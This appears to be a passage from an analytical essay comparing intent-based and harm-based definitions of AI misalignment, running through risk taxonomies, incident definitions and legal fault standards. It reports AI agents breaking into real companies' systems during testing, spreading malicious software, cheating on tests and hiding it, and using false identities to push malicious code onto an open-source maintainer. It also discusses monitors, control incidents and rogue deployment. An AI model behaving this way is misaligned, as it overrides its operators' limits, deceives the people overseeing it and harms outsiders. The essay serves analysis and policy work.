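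Defining alignment by intent separates these cases, but oddly it gives one of the better defences to Opus 4.7, the Anthropic model that did the most damage. Opus 4.7 believed it had permission and usually backed off when it saw that it didn't. However, when the researchers asked it what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, which weakens this defence. Anthropic would surely not have accepted a one in four chance of attacking an uninvolved company, and an agent trying to do what Anthropic wanted should have taken that into account.

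Biased reasoning is a hard case for defining alignment by intent, which normally excuses a false belief. The separate copies of Mythos 5 could recognise a real system when they had no task to finish. If the drive to finish the task helped produce the false belief, the belief is a poor excuse. But Anthropic couldn't show that Mythos 5 knew its belief was false, so the model isn't clearly like Christiano's example of a system that knows its operator objects and secretly goes ahead.

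A reckless model can count as aligned under the definition by intent if it is sincerely trying to serve its operator, and under the definition by harm if nothing bad happens. Mythos 5's "severely harmful" actions in Anthropic's simulated exercise hurt nobody. On the real internet, its malicious software reached only security firms, as far as Anthropic knows, but the model had no control over who would install it.

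Expected harm is a better measure here, as long as it isn't based on Mythos 5's own estimate that the chance of a real target was 5% or less. A careful person with the same evidence would have put that chance much higher. But engineers can't use expected harm to work out what to repair. The early Opus 4.6 needed a command that let it give up, Opus 4.7 needed to check whether it had permission, and Mythos 5 probably needed more training on tasks that it couldn't complete.

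## How risk categories and incident counts use intent

Writers on AI risk mostly group risks by intent, whether a person's or a machine's, while some official definitions of an AI incident start from harm. The deletion of a database can be classed as misalignment on one list, classed as a mistake on another and left off a third.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI, meaning harm serious enough to matter to humanity as a whole. The first author is Rohin Shah, who had defended Christiano's definition in 2018. The paper describes four areas of risk:

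- Misuse is when a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment is when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it might give confident answers that human checkers accept but that it knows are wrong.
- Mistakes are harms that the system causes without realising it. An agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
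- Structural risks are structural harms that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or controls, would not have prevented.

Misalignment in this sense requires both harm and knowledge, so it matches neither of the two definitions. The misinformed agent that deletes a live database isn't misaligned, because it doesn't know it is causing harm. A hostile agent that deletes a worthless duplicate isn't misaligned in this sense either, because it harms nobody, though it is misaligned by Christiano's definition.

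The line between misalignment and mistakes therefore depends on what counts as knowledge. Shah and colleagues use a "very expansive notion" of knowledge for brevity and define it more precisely later in the paper. The expansive notion covers a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias, as well as one whose training led it to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good, so a model can count as misaligned without hiding anything.

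In this wide sense, Claude Mythos 5 arguably knew that it was attacking real systems, since separate copies of the model recognised most of the same evidence as real. In the everyday sense, it may have been mistaken. But the wide sense can also cover ordinary carelessness. If training rewards an agent for finishing quickly, the agent may learn to skip checks. One person could call that habit an instinctive bias, and another could say that the agent didn't know what was in the database.

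The four areas are meant to group risks that need similar remedies. If the user is an adversary, developers need to restrict access to dangerous capabilities. If the AI system is the adversary, developers need to train it better, and to monitor it and limit its access as they would for an untrusted employee. If there is no adversary, Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well for AI mistakes as it does for human ones.

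For this reason they leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. They argue that standard practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They do list four precautions against AI mistakes: making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking that their actions are safe before allowing them, and releasing them in stages. They also leave out structural risks, because these usually need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't supply alone.

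The argument for setting mistakes aside works only because the threshold for severe harm is so high, as Shah and colleagues partly acknowledge. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes presumably fall below it. The argument doesn't work for an airline or a company that keeps customer records. Remedies also overlap more than the categories suggest. For example, an agent without permission to delete live data can't delete it, whether by mistake, through recklessness or out of malice.

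Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a developer who builds a harmful system on purpose fits neither misuse nor misalignment, because both are defined as going against the developer's intent.

### What "accident" leaves out

In its announcement of the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) called the third area "accidents" instead of "mistakes". The division between accidents and misuse is older, and Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticised it in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argued that both words direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a person did something wrong or a machine failed. People who look only at that step can miss the conditions that made it likely.

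Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected her, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Better sensors wouldn't have removed that competitive pressure, even if the death can be called an accident.

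In another example, AI makes it easier to find a rival's nuclear missiles. The rival then has more reason to fire first in a crisis, in case it loses the missiles. Nobody has misused the technology, and it works exactly as its makers wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such risks structural, and this is roughly the sense in which Shah and colleagues use the word. (Dafoe is also an author of their paper.)

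In a 2023 LessWrong post, the AI researcher David Krueger objected to the word "accident" because he thought it makes a disaster sound like bad luck, when the cause might be developers who knew about the risk and went ahead. The word covers both harm that nobody could have foreseen and harm that somebody foresaw and accepted. Krueger's point is about people, but version 3 of the database example, in which an agent sees a warning and continues, raises a similar problem.

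Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell include the second kind in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of harms to society as a whole. They sort harms into six types by who is accountable and whether those people acted deliberately. In the first type, so many people build the technology that nobody in particular is responsible. In the second, the creators didn't expect a large effect, and in the third, they expected a good one and were wrong. The fourth is wilful indifference, where creators pursue something like profit and knowingly allow harm as a side effect. The last two are deliberate weaponisation, by criminals and by states.

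This taxonomy covers the harmful developer, whom the DeepMind areas omit. It has the opposite weakness, though, because it barely accounts for the system's own aims. If well-meaning developers release a product that causes harm, the case can fall under the same type whether the product was secretly working against them or was just unreliable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, also separates risks mainly by human intent, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliability, such as a system inventing a legal precedent, and loss of control, such as a system escaping human oversight. Shah and colleagues would class the first as a mistake and the second, if the system knew what it was doing, as misalignment.

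The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks taken from published frameworks, has one column for intent and another for whether a human or an AI system caused the risk. Having both columns avoids some of the confusion over whose intent is meant. An entry is intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is an unexpected one, and "other" if the source doesn't make this clear. In 2024, the first version covered 777 risks, of which 35% were intentional, 37% unintentional and the rest "other". These percentages count risks that writers have described, so they don't measure how often such harms have happened.

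The repository defines "intentional" more broadly than Ward and colleagues do in their formal definition. In their garage example, the loss of Alice's car was only a side effect, but the repository's rule would make it intentional because Bob expected it. The repository's rule would likewise reclassify the harm as intentional if an agent understood the warning about the database and deleted the database anyway.

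Sometimes "intentional" refers only to an attacker's intent. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, divide AI incidents into intentional ones, such as planted backdoors and poisoned training data, and unintentional ones, such as user error and "unauthorized decisions". An incident in which an AI agent deliberately exceeds its authority would seem to count as unintentional under this division.

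### METR's catalogue of deliberate acts

METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, also keeps a public catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. By June 2026 it contained 44 cases in which agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions". If an agent destroyed a company's records because it had the wrong facts, the case would not qualify, however large the loss.

METR scores each case for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In the middle, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut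 it down.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

The total depends on which cases METR selected and companies disclosed, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 cases from its own capability tests, keeping only the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Companies supplied two cases anonymously, and another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards. A company that publishes more about its models will therefore appear more often. METR also warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

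The scores don't measure damage either. An agent that cheats on a programming test and carefully hides it can score higher than one that openly deletes a live database. METR collected the cases for a report on whether agents could set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of themselves running outside their developers' control. An agent's honest mistakes are poor evidence about that, so the scoring suits METR's purpose, but it makes the catalogue unsuitable for estimating how much damage AI failures cause.

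The word "deliberately" also raises again the problem of identifying intent in a machine. METR has full transcripts from its own tests, but for cases from public documents it often has only a short description. METR says this makes those cases harder to grade and interpret. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, helps score the cases by ranking them within each tier, and seven of the cases come from its own system card.

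### Incidents defined by harm

In 2024, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't is a hazard.

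The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" similarly but sets a higher threshold. An incident or malfunction must lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Neither definition depends on what the system was trying to do or whether anyone meant harm, so a hacker's attack and an honest mistake can both count.

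The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. Its entry on the break-ins by Claude models, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, classifies them as an AI incident because the harm was "realized, not just potential". The explanation is AI-generated, and the OECD says the monitor's contents don't represent its official views. Still, the reasoning follows the definition, and would have been the same whether Anthropic blamed its test environment, as it did in July, or its models as well, as it did in September.

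Counting by harm can leave out behaviour that would worry most people. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, takes its main example from a UK AI Security Institute test in which agents running on Mythos 5 and other models took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

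If that finding is right, these would be ten hazards and no incidents under the OECD's definition. But the finding depends on where the threshold for harm is set. The maintainer presumably lost some time dealing with people who didn't exist, which could be judged either a harm to him or only a nuisance. The same agent would clearly have caused an incident if a more trusting maintainer had accepted the code, so the classification partly reflects his caution rather than the agent's behaviour.

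Eurasia Review proposes a common record for events in which an AI agent acts beyond its assignment. The record would include the assignment, the unassigned action the agent took, the evidence, and any effect on outsiders, and it would separate what investigators observed from their hypotheses about the agent's intentions. This is a good idea because people who define alignment differently could work from the same facts. Someone interested in harm could count the effects on outsiders and someone interested in intent could study the evidence for it, and neither would have to accept the other's total.

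### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It introduces the term "SI control incident", with a definition that starts from neither harm nor a hostile aim. SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision.

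A control incident happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. The limits can be explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures, but they must be meant to define the scope of the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary told the agent to take the action. The incident does not have to affect anyone outside the organisation.

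The definition doesn't depend on what the agent knew, so an agent that crosses a limit because it misunderstood it can cause a control incident, as long as the action is significant. The attempt to plant code in the open-source project would also count, even though the maintainer rejected it, because the definition doesn't require outside effects. If an agent comes close to causing a control incident, or creates a foreseeable risk of one, the agencies call it a near-miss.

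The guidance distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. An event can be both, for instance if an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent can cause a control incident without breaching anyone's security, by making an unauthorised payment or moving a piece of machinery. An event still counts as a control incident if the agent exploited a fault that people introduced, such as a company's own configuration error.

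"Uninstructed" is the hardest word to apply. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls it the critical qualifier and says the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. That is easy to answer if the operator wrote the mandate down, and the guidance advises operators to state the task's scope and limits clearly. It is harder if the limit was only implicit. An engineer who asks for more disk space has implicitly ruled out deleting live data, but he may also have ruled out many other things that neither he nor the agent has thought about. Deciding what he implicitly wanted is close to the problem Christiano faced with "what H wants".

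The guidance treats an agent as instructed if it acts on a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants for the agent to read and obey) or if its model has a deliberately planted backdoor. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls excluding these cases a blind spot. He also complains that the guidance is addressed to the organisations that train and test agents, not to the outsiders who get hurt.

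His second complaint is stronger than his first. An agent that obeyed an attacker presents a different main problem from one that went out of bounds on its own, and the attack can still count as a cybersecurity incident. This distinction doesn't help the company that lost its data. The guidance tells developers to notify affected parties, but its advice on preparing for an incident is no use to a company that didn't know an agent was coming.

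The executive counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing at four AI companies between July and October 2026. His own tally is over 80, and he says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. He sells security services and doesn't explain in detail how he arrived at these figures. But if the proportion is roughly right, a list of only the incidents that affected outsiders would be about half as long as a list of every incident that breached a limit.

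According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering one guide to cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another to misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Guidance on highly capable agents would be separate. The second guide would cover both malicious users and faulty machines, which DeepMind's risk areas were designed to keep apart.

### Scores in tests

Researchers who test models also have to choose whether to score intent or harm. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow sets of bad answers. They measured misalignment by looking for malicious intent in the models' replies. By this measure, a model that gives dangerous medical advice in good faith has made an error but hasn't shown misalignment. BlueDot classifies its medical AI the same way.

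Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, instead rate the harmful action in each of their 20 test scenarios by its consequences, on a ten-point scale. The rating depends on what the action does to the world, who suffers, whether anyone can undo it, and whether its effects are limited. A trivial and fully reversible action gets 2. Irreversible harm to an organisation gets 5, and grave but limited harm to someone's life, liberty or safety gets 8. They exclude catastrophes, which would get 10.

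The scale is meant to measure consequences, so an agent that refuses a verified emergency-room request gets 8, while one that hides its own actions from an audit gets 7. The refusal puts a patient who needs treatment in more immediate danger. These scores can look strange to someone who thinks of misalignment as bad intent, because the refusal may come from excessive caution and the concealment from something much worse.

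Das and colleagues define a misaligned agent as one that pursues a goal its operator or user didn't request and wouldn't endorse. They use the scale only to rate how bad the action's consequences would be. Judging misalignment and harm separately seems better than combining them in one number, but the scale doesn't fully separate them, because some of its levels mention misalignment as well as harm.

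Applying the scale also takes a lot of judgment. Destroying the only copy of a team's internal wiki scores 6 and deleting the only off-site backup scores 8, although both might be described as irreversible harm to an organisation. Deleting a live database with no other copy could reasonably score anything from 5 to 8.

### The deleted database under each scheme

The table below assumes that the engineer in version 1 was honestly mistaken. If he lied out of a grudge, the case would count as misuse under the DeepMind areas and as intentional harm by a human in the MIT repository. It still wouldn't be a control incident, because someone directed the agent to treat the database as unused. METR would also exclude it, because the agent did what its user wanted.

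The table omits Critch and Russell's types because losing one company's database does not harm society as a whole. The ratings for the harm-based schemes are the same in every version because those schemes look only at the outcome. They would change if the hostile agent deleted a worthless duplicate. That event would no longer be on the OECD's list of incidents but might stay in METR's catalogue.

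| Scheme | Version 1: the agent has false information | Version 2: the agent never checks | Version 3: the agent continues after a warning | Version 4: the agent wants to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake | Mistake, unless skipping checks is a learned bias | Misalignment if it understood the warning, otherwise a mistake | Misalignment |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction at most, since the error was human | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
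| MIT AI Risk Repository | Unintentional | Unintentional | Intentional if it expected the loss | Intentional |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Left out | Left out | Included if it understood the warning | Included |
| OECD definition | Incident | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident if the loss is serious harm to property | Same as version 1 | Same as version 1 | Same as version 1 |
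| NIST, NSA and CISA | Probably not a control incident | Probably a control incident, because it broke an implicit limit | Control incident | Control incident |
| Wang and colleagues | Not misaligned | Not misaligned | Not misaligned without malice | Misaligned |
| Das and colleagues | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 |

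## Legal standards between intent and outcome

Courts have long had to judge harm that nobody intended, and they have standards that fall between judging by intent alone and judging by outcome alone. Criminal law assigns degrees of blame according to what people wanted, what they knew and what they should have noticed. Civil law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation, often ignores what the defendant was thinking and compares their conduct with a reasonable person's.

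### Degrees of fault

The Model Penal Code, which American legal scholars wrote as a template for state legislatures, uses four degrees of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, they run from most to least blameworthy, and legislatures were supposed to use them in place of vague older terms such as "wickedly". Under a fifth standard, strict liability, someone can be liable without any of these four.

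| Standard | What it requires | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the harm | Version 4, in which the agent wants to do damage |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain that the harm will follow | Version 3, if the agent took the warning to mean that the company would certainly lose data it needed |
| Recklessness | Knowing about a serious and unjustified risk, and going ahead | Version 3, if the agent saw that the loss was a real possibility |
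| Negligence | Missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Version 2, in which the agent never checks |
| Strict liability | Causing the harm | Any version |

In Version 1, the engineer wrongly says that the database is unused. If a careful assistant would have believed him, the agent's conduct meets none of the first four standards. The engineer may have been negligent himself. If he lied out of a grudge, he acted with purpose and the agent was only his instrument.

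Anthropic found recklessness in its own models after the 2026 break-ins. Under New York's penal law, reprinted in FindLaw's *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states*, a reckless person is aware of a risk and disregards it, while a criminally negligent person fails to perceive it. Both require a "gross deviation" from what a reasonable person would do. In a civil case, an ordinary lack of reasonable care is usually enough. So if a person had deleted the database without checking, the company might win a lawsuit against them even though no prosecutor could convict them.

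### Ayres and Balkin's proposal

If a rule applies only to someone with a guilty state of mind, a company might escape it by giving the work to a program. To prevent this, law professors Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should hold AI programs to objective standards, because today's programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. In practice, those standards would apply to people and companies, because they are always responsible for using the technology.

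In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. Principals are already liable for much of what their human agents do, and Ayres and Balkin would treat AI programs similarly. A company could be liable for what a program does on its behalf, for designing, training or supervising the program badly, or for hosting a program that it should have known was dangerous to others. They argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

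They borrow two methods from existing law. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to ignore intention and ask whether people behaved reasonably. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, it would be enough to show that the people who designed, maintained or deployed the program acted unreasonably. Where the law already sets a stricter standard, as it does for people who manage other people's money, the same standard would apply to AI.

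Ayres and Balkin's main example is a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. An American public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A chatbot can't have malice if it has no intentions, so a public figure could never win on that basis. Ayres and Balkin would instead treat the chatbot as a badly designed product. The court would consider whether its designers had taken reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model, filtering its output and warning users. A user who publishes the false accusations does have intentions, so the ordinary rules would apply, along with a duty to check the chatbot's claims.

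Ayres and Balkin accept that the law often has good reason to consider a person's state of mind. If people had to pay for every careless falsehood about a politician, many would keep quiet even when they were right. But a program has no liberty to protect and isn't afraid of being sued, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

### Objections to the proposal

Even if chatbots can't fear lawsuits, the companies that make them can. A company liable for every careless falsehood about a public figure might also block accurate criticism, and its users would lose information. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect a malicious speaker just because other people want to listen. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the malice rule also protects honest mistakes. That protection benefits readers as well as speakers, and a negligence standard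 would remove some of it.

The proposal to presume intention seems too broad. Ayres and Balkin support it with the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which treats people as having wanted a result if they knew it was at least substantially certain. This would cover Bob, who burned down his garage knowing that the fire would destroy Alice's car. But a consequence can be foreseeable without being certain, or without the agent having foreseen it. The company's loss was foreseeable in version 2, so the presumption would treat the agent that never checked like the agent that wanted to do damage. Ayres and Balkin don't use the presumption in their worked examples, defamation and copyright, and their proposal would probably be better without it.

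Other lawyers think the law should sometimes treat AI systems as having intentions. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. A court could then distinguish the OpenAI agents, which had identified their attack as out of scope, from a program that had malfunctioned. It would also face all the difficulties of finding intent in a machine. Ayres and Balkin's approach avoids most of these difficulties because a court can find that a company gave an agent too many permissions without deciding what the agent intended.

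Rajagopalan raises a more practical problem in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She points out that the law has recognised nonhuman persons, including corporations and Hindu idols, for two thousand years, but always through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents can act without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable human who bears responsibility. A rule that holds people responsible does little for a victim who can't find them. Rajagopalan doesn't think legal personhood for AI is the answer, because her concern is whether anyone can enforce the law.

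### The European directive and AB 316

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), comes closer to judging by outcome. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

The victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The second presumption could help victims of AI systems, whose internal workings even experts struggle to interpret. The manufacturer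 can try to rebut either presumption.

Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect, either when the product went on the market or while they still controlled it. Member states can keep existing rules that remove this defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product. AI developers may want to use the defence, since nobody can fully predict what a large model will do, but it would be hard to use for a failure as widely reported as an agent deleting a live database.

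The directive wouldn't help the company in the database example. It gives a right to compensation only to people, not companies, and excludes data used for professional purposes. If the agent had deleted a family's photographs, the family could make a claim. But if the father had told the agent that the photographs were duplicates, a court might find that the agent wasn't defective, or reduce the compensation because he was partly at fault. So what the agent was told can matter even when nobody has to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

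California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is more limited. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case where this defence had succeeded, but described one where a company had tried it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

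Under AB 316, plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case, as the committee explained. The enacted law also specifically allows relevant evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, which two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried the bill would keep out. If the company in version 1 sued the agent's developer, the developer couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but it could point out that the company's engineer had given the agent false information.

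### Crimes committed by a machine

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, mainly require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't determine who compensates victims. Both laws define "catastrophic risk" in the same way. The definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

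A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".
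- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition thus describes AI conduct by reference to crimes that normally require a guilty state of mind. Theft requires an intent to deprive someone of property. Murder usually requires an intent to kill, though extreme indifference to human life can also be enough. Suppose an AI agent at a bank transfers $2 billion of customers' money to the wrong account. If a person did this on purpose, it would be theft, but if they had confused two account numbers, it would be a mistake. Imagining that a human made the transfer therefore doesn't settle whether it was a crime unless we know what the human was thinking.

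If only the transfer mattered, and not the state of mind, the reference to theft would add very little, because almost any large, unauthorised transfer would count. Looking for something in the machine that corresponds to intent would require the kind of evidence that Anthropic gathered about Mythos 5. The most workable reading is probably to infer a state of mind from the conduct and the circumstances, as juries do with people. For example, if the agent hid the transfer and altered the records, that would suggest an intent to steal, as it would if a person had done it.

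New York's penal law helps little. The New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of terms* defines an act as a bodily movement, and conduct as an act or omission together with its accompanying mental state. Software has no body, and this definition of conduct would make mental state part of the test again. The definitions also apply only to the penal law, while the RAISE Act is part of the general business law.

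The original RAISE Act had the same problem more obviously. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) referred to crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". An agent that killed a hundred people through extreme carelessness might have met that test, because killing someone through gross carelessness can be a crime. The amended law lists only four crimes. If the law is read as requiring the mental element of those crimes, a purely careless agent could kill a hundred people without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, unless it had also done something else on the list.

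This matters more for reporting than for planning. A developer can prepare for large, unauthorised transfers without knowing why an agent might make one. But New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it meets the legal definition, and California requires a report within 15 days of discovery. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its conclusion about why its models had broken into real companies. A cautious developer would therefore report the harm before studying the agent's reasoning.

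### Who pays

A liability rule determines who pays for harm, not whether the system was aligned. English law once confused similar questions. For centuries, coroners' juries could declare an object that had killed someone a deodand, and its owner then had to forfeit it or pay its value. The New Indian Express (2026) describes how a jury did this to a railway locomotive in 1841 and valued it at £1,000. Five years later, Parliament abolished the practice and gave families the right to sue over a wrongful death, so nobody needed to decide anymore whether an object like the locomotive was to blame.

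A manufacturer can therefore owe large damages for an aligned system and nothing for a misaligned one. If the hostile agent deletes a worthless duplicate, nobody can claim for a loss, even though the agent intended to do damage. The EU directive covers a family's photographs but not a company's records, yet an agent that deletes files without checking is no better aligned when the files belong to a company. Legislators may also choose a liability rule for reasons unrelated to the system's behaviour, such as who can most easily afford insurance.

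### Alignment as a standard of care

The standard of reasonable care in negligence law could serve as a definition of alignment, even though the rules about payment can't. A system would be aligned if it reliably took the care a reasonable person with the same information would take, both to do what its operator wants and to avoid harming other people. This differs from the definition by intent because meaning well isn't enough, and from the definition by harm because a careful system that causes harm through bad luck still counts as aligned.

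The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution when:

B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, B should be compared with the reduction in expected loss. For the database, the expected harm, P × L, was $5,000 in version 1 and higher in versions 2 and 3. Suppose making a backup first would cost $100 and prevent nearly all of the loss.

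All three agents, including the misinformed one, should then have made a backup, so all three are misaligned by this standard. For version 1, this is stricter than the definition by intent. But if a backup was impossible and the company would have lost far more by leaving the disk full, the misinformed agent could be aligned under a standard of care even though it destroyed the data.

A standard of care also protects outsiders. Suppose the engineer knows that the database belongs to another firm and doesn't mind deleting it. An agent that deletes it for him is aligned by intent but not by a standard of care, because a reasonable person wouldn't destroy another firm's data to free disk space.

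In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that developers design agents to obey human laws, including those on torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) as well as crimes. An agent that followed negligence law would have to take reasonable care before it acted, whereas a liability rule only makes somebody pay damages after the harm.

Someone would still have to decide what counts as reasonable for a machine. An agent can search a server's logs in seconds, so checking is much less of a burden for it than for a person, and Hand's formula would require it to check more often. But an agent may miss something that any experienced engineer would notice. Judging it by an engineer's standard seems fair if it is doing an engineer's job, since the company loses the same data either way. The probabilities in the formula are also hard to estimate fairly once everybody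 knows what happened.

Courts usually judge one action at a time, but alignment is supposed to be a lasting property of a system. A careful driver can be negligent once, so the definition needs the word "reliably". As with the definition by harm, someone would have to set an acceptable failure rate, and that rate should be lower when a failure could do more damage.

A standard of care is weakest against a hostile agent that behaves well while it waits for a better opportunity. Such an agent might check every database and make every backup for months, and so meet the standard throughout. Anyone who defines alignment by this standard would still need to look for evidence of what the agent is trying to do.

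## Objections to the definition by harm

The simplest version of the definition by harm counts only the harm a system has caused. The objections below refute this version. Most replies to them use expected harm instead, which is easier to defend but harder to apply.

### Explaining every failure afterwards

Großmann objects that if a harmful outcome is enough to prove misalignment, then misalignment becomes an explanation for every failure, and nobody can test that explanation. Suppose an investigator says that an agent deleted a database because it was misaligned, and her only evidence is the missing database. She has only given the deletion another name, and no evidence could show that she is wrong.

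In Großmann's example, an AI system invents the Transformer in 2000. Researchers actually published this neural network design, which underlies today's language models, in 2017. Given what people wanted and knew in 2000, the system might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a definition based on outcomes would make the system misaligned in retrospect. The verdict could never be final, because more consequences might still appear.

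One can reply that we should judge a system by the harm a careful person would have expected beforehand. By this test, the system of 2000 remains aligned whatever happens later. So does a system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, even if a new disease later turns out to depend on similar binding. The test also lets an engineer make predictions, such as that an agent will delete live data in fewer than one job in 10,000, and check them against the agent's record.

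However, people find it hard to ignore an outcome they know about. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) had 76 Stanford students listen to a half-hour recording about a city's new drawbridge. If ice or debris got stuck under the bridge in winter, the river could flood. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge, but employing one would cost $100,000 a year, while a flood would do $1 million of damage. The students therefore had to decide whether the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

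Some students heard a planning meeting, and 24% would have hired an operator. Others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 58% held the city liable for not hiring one. In a third group, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to imagine other ways events could have turned out, but 56% still held the city liable.

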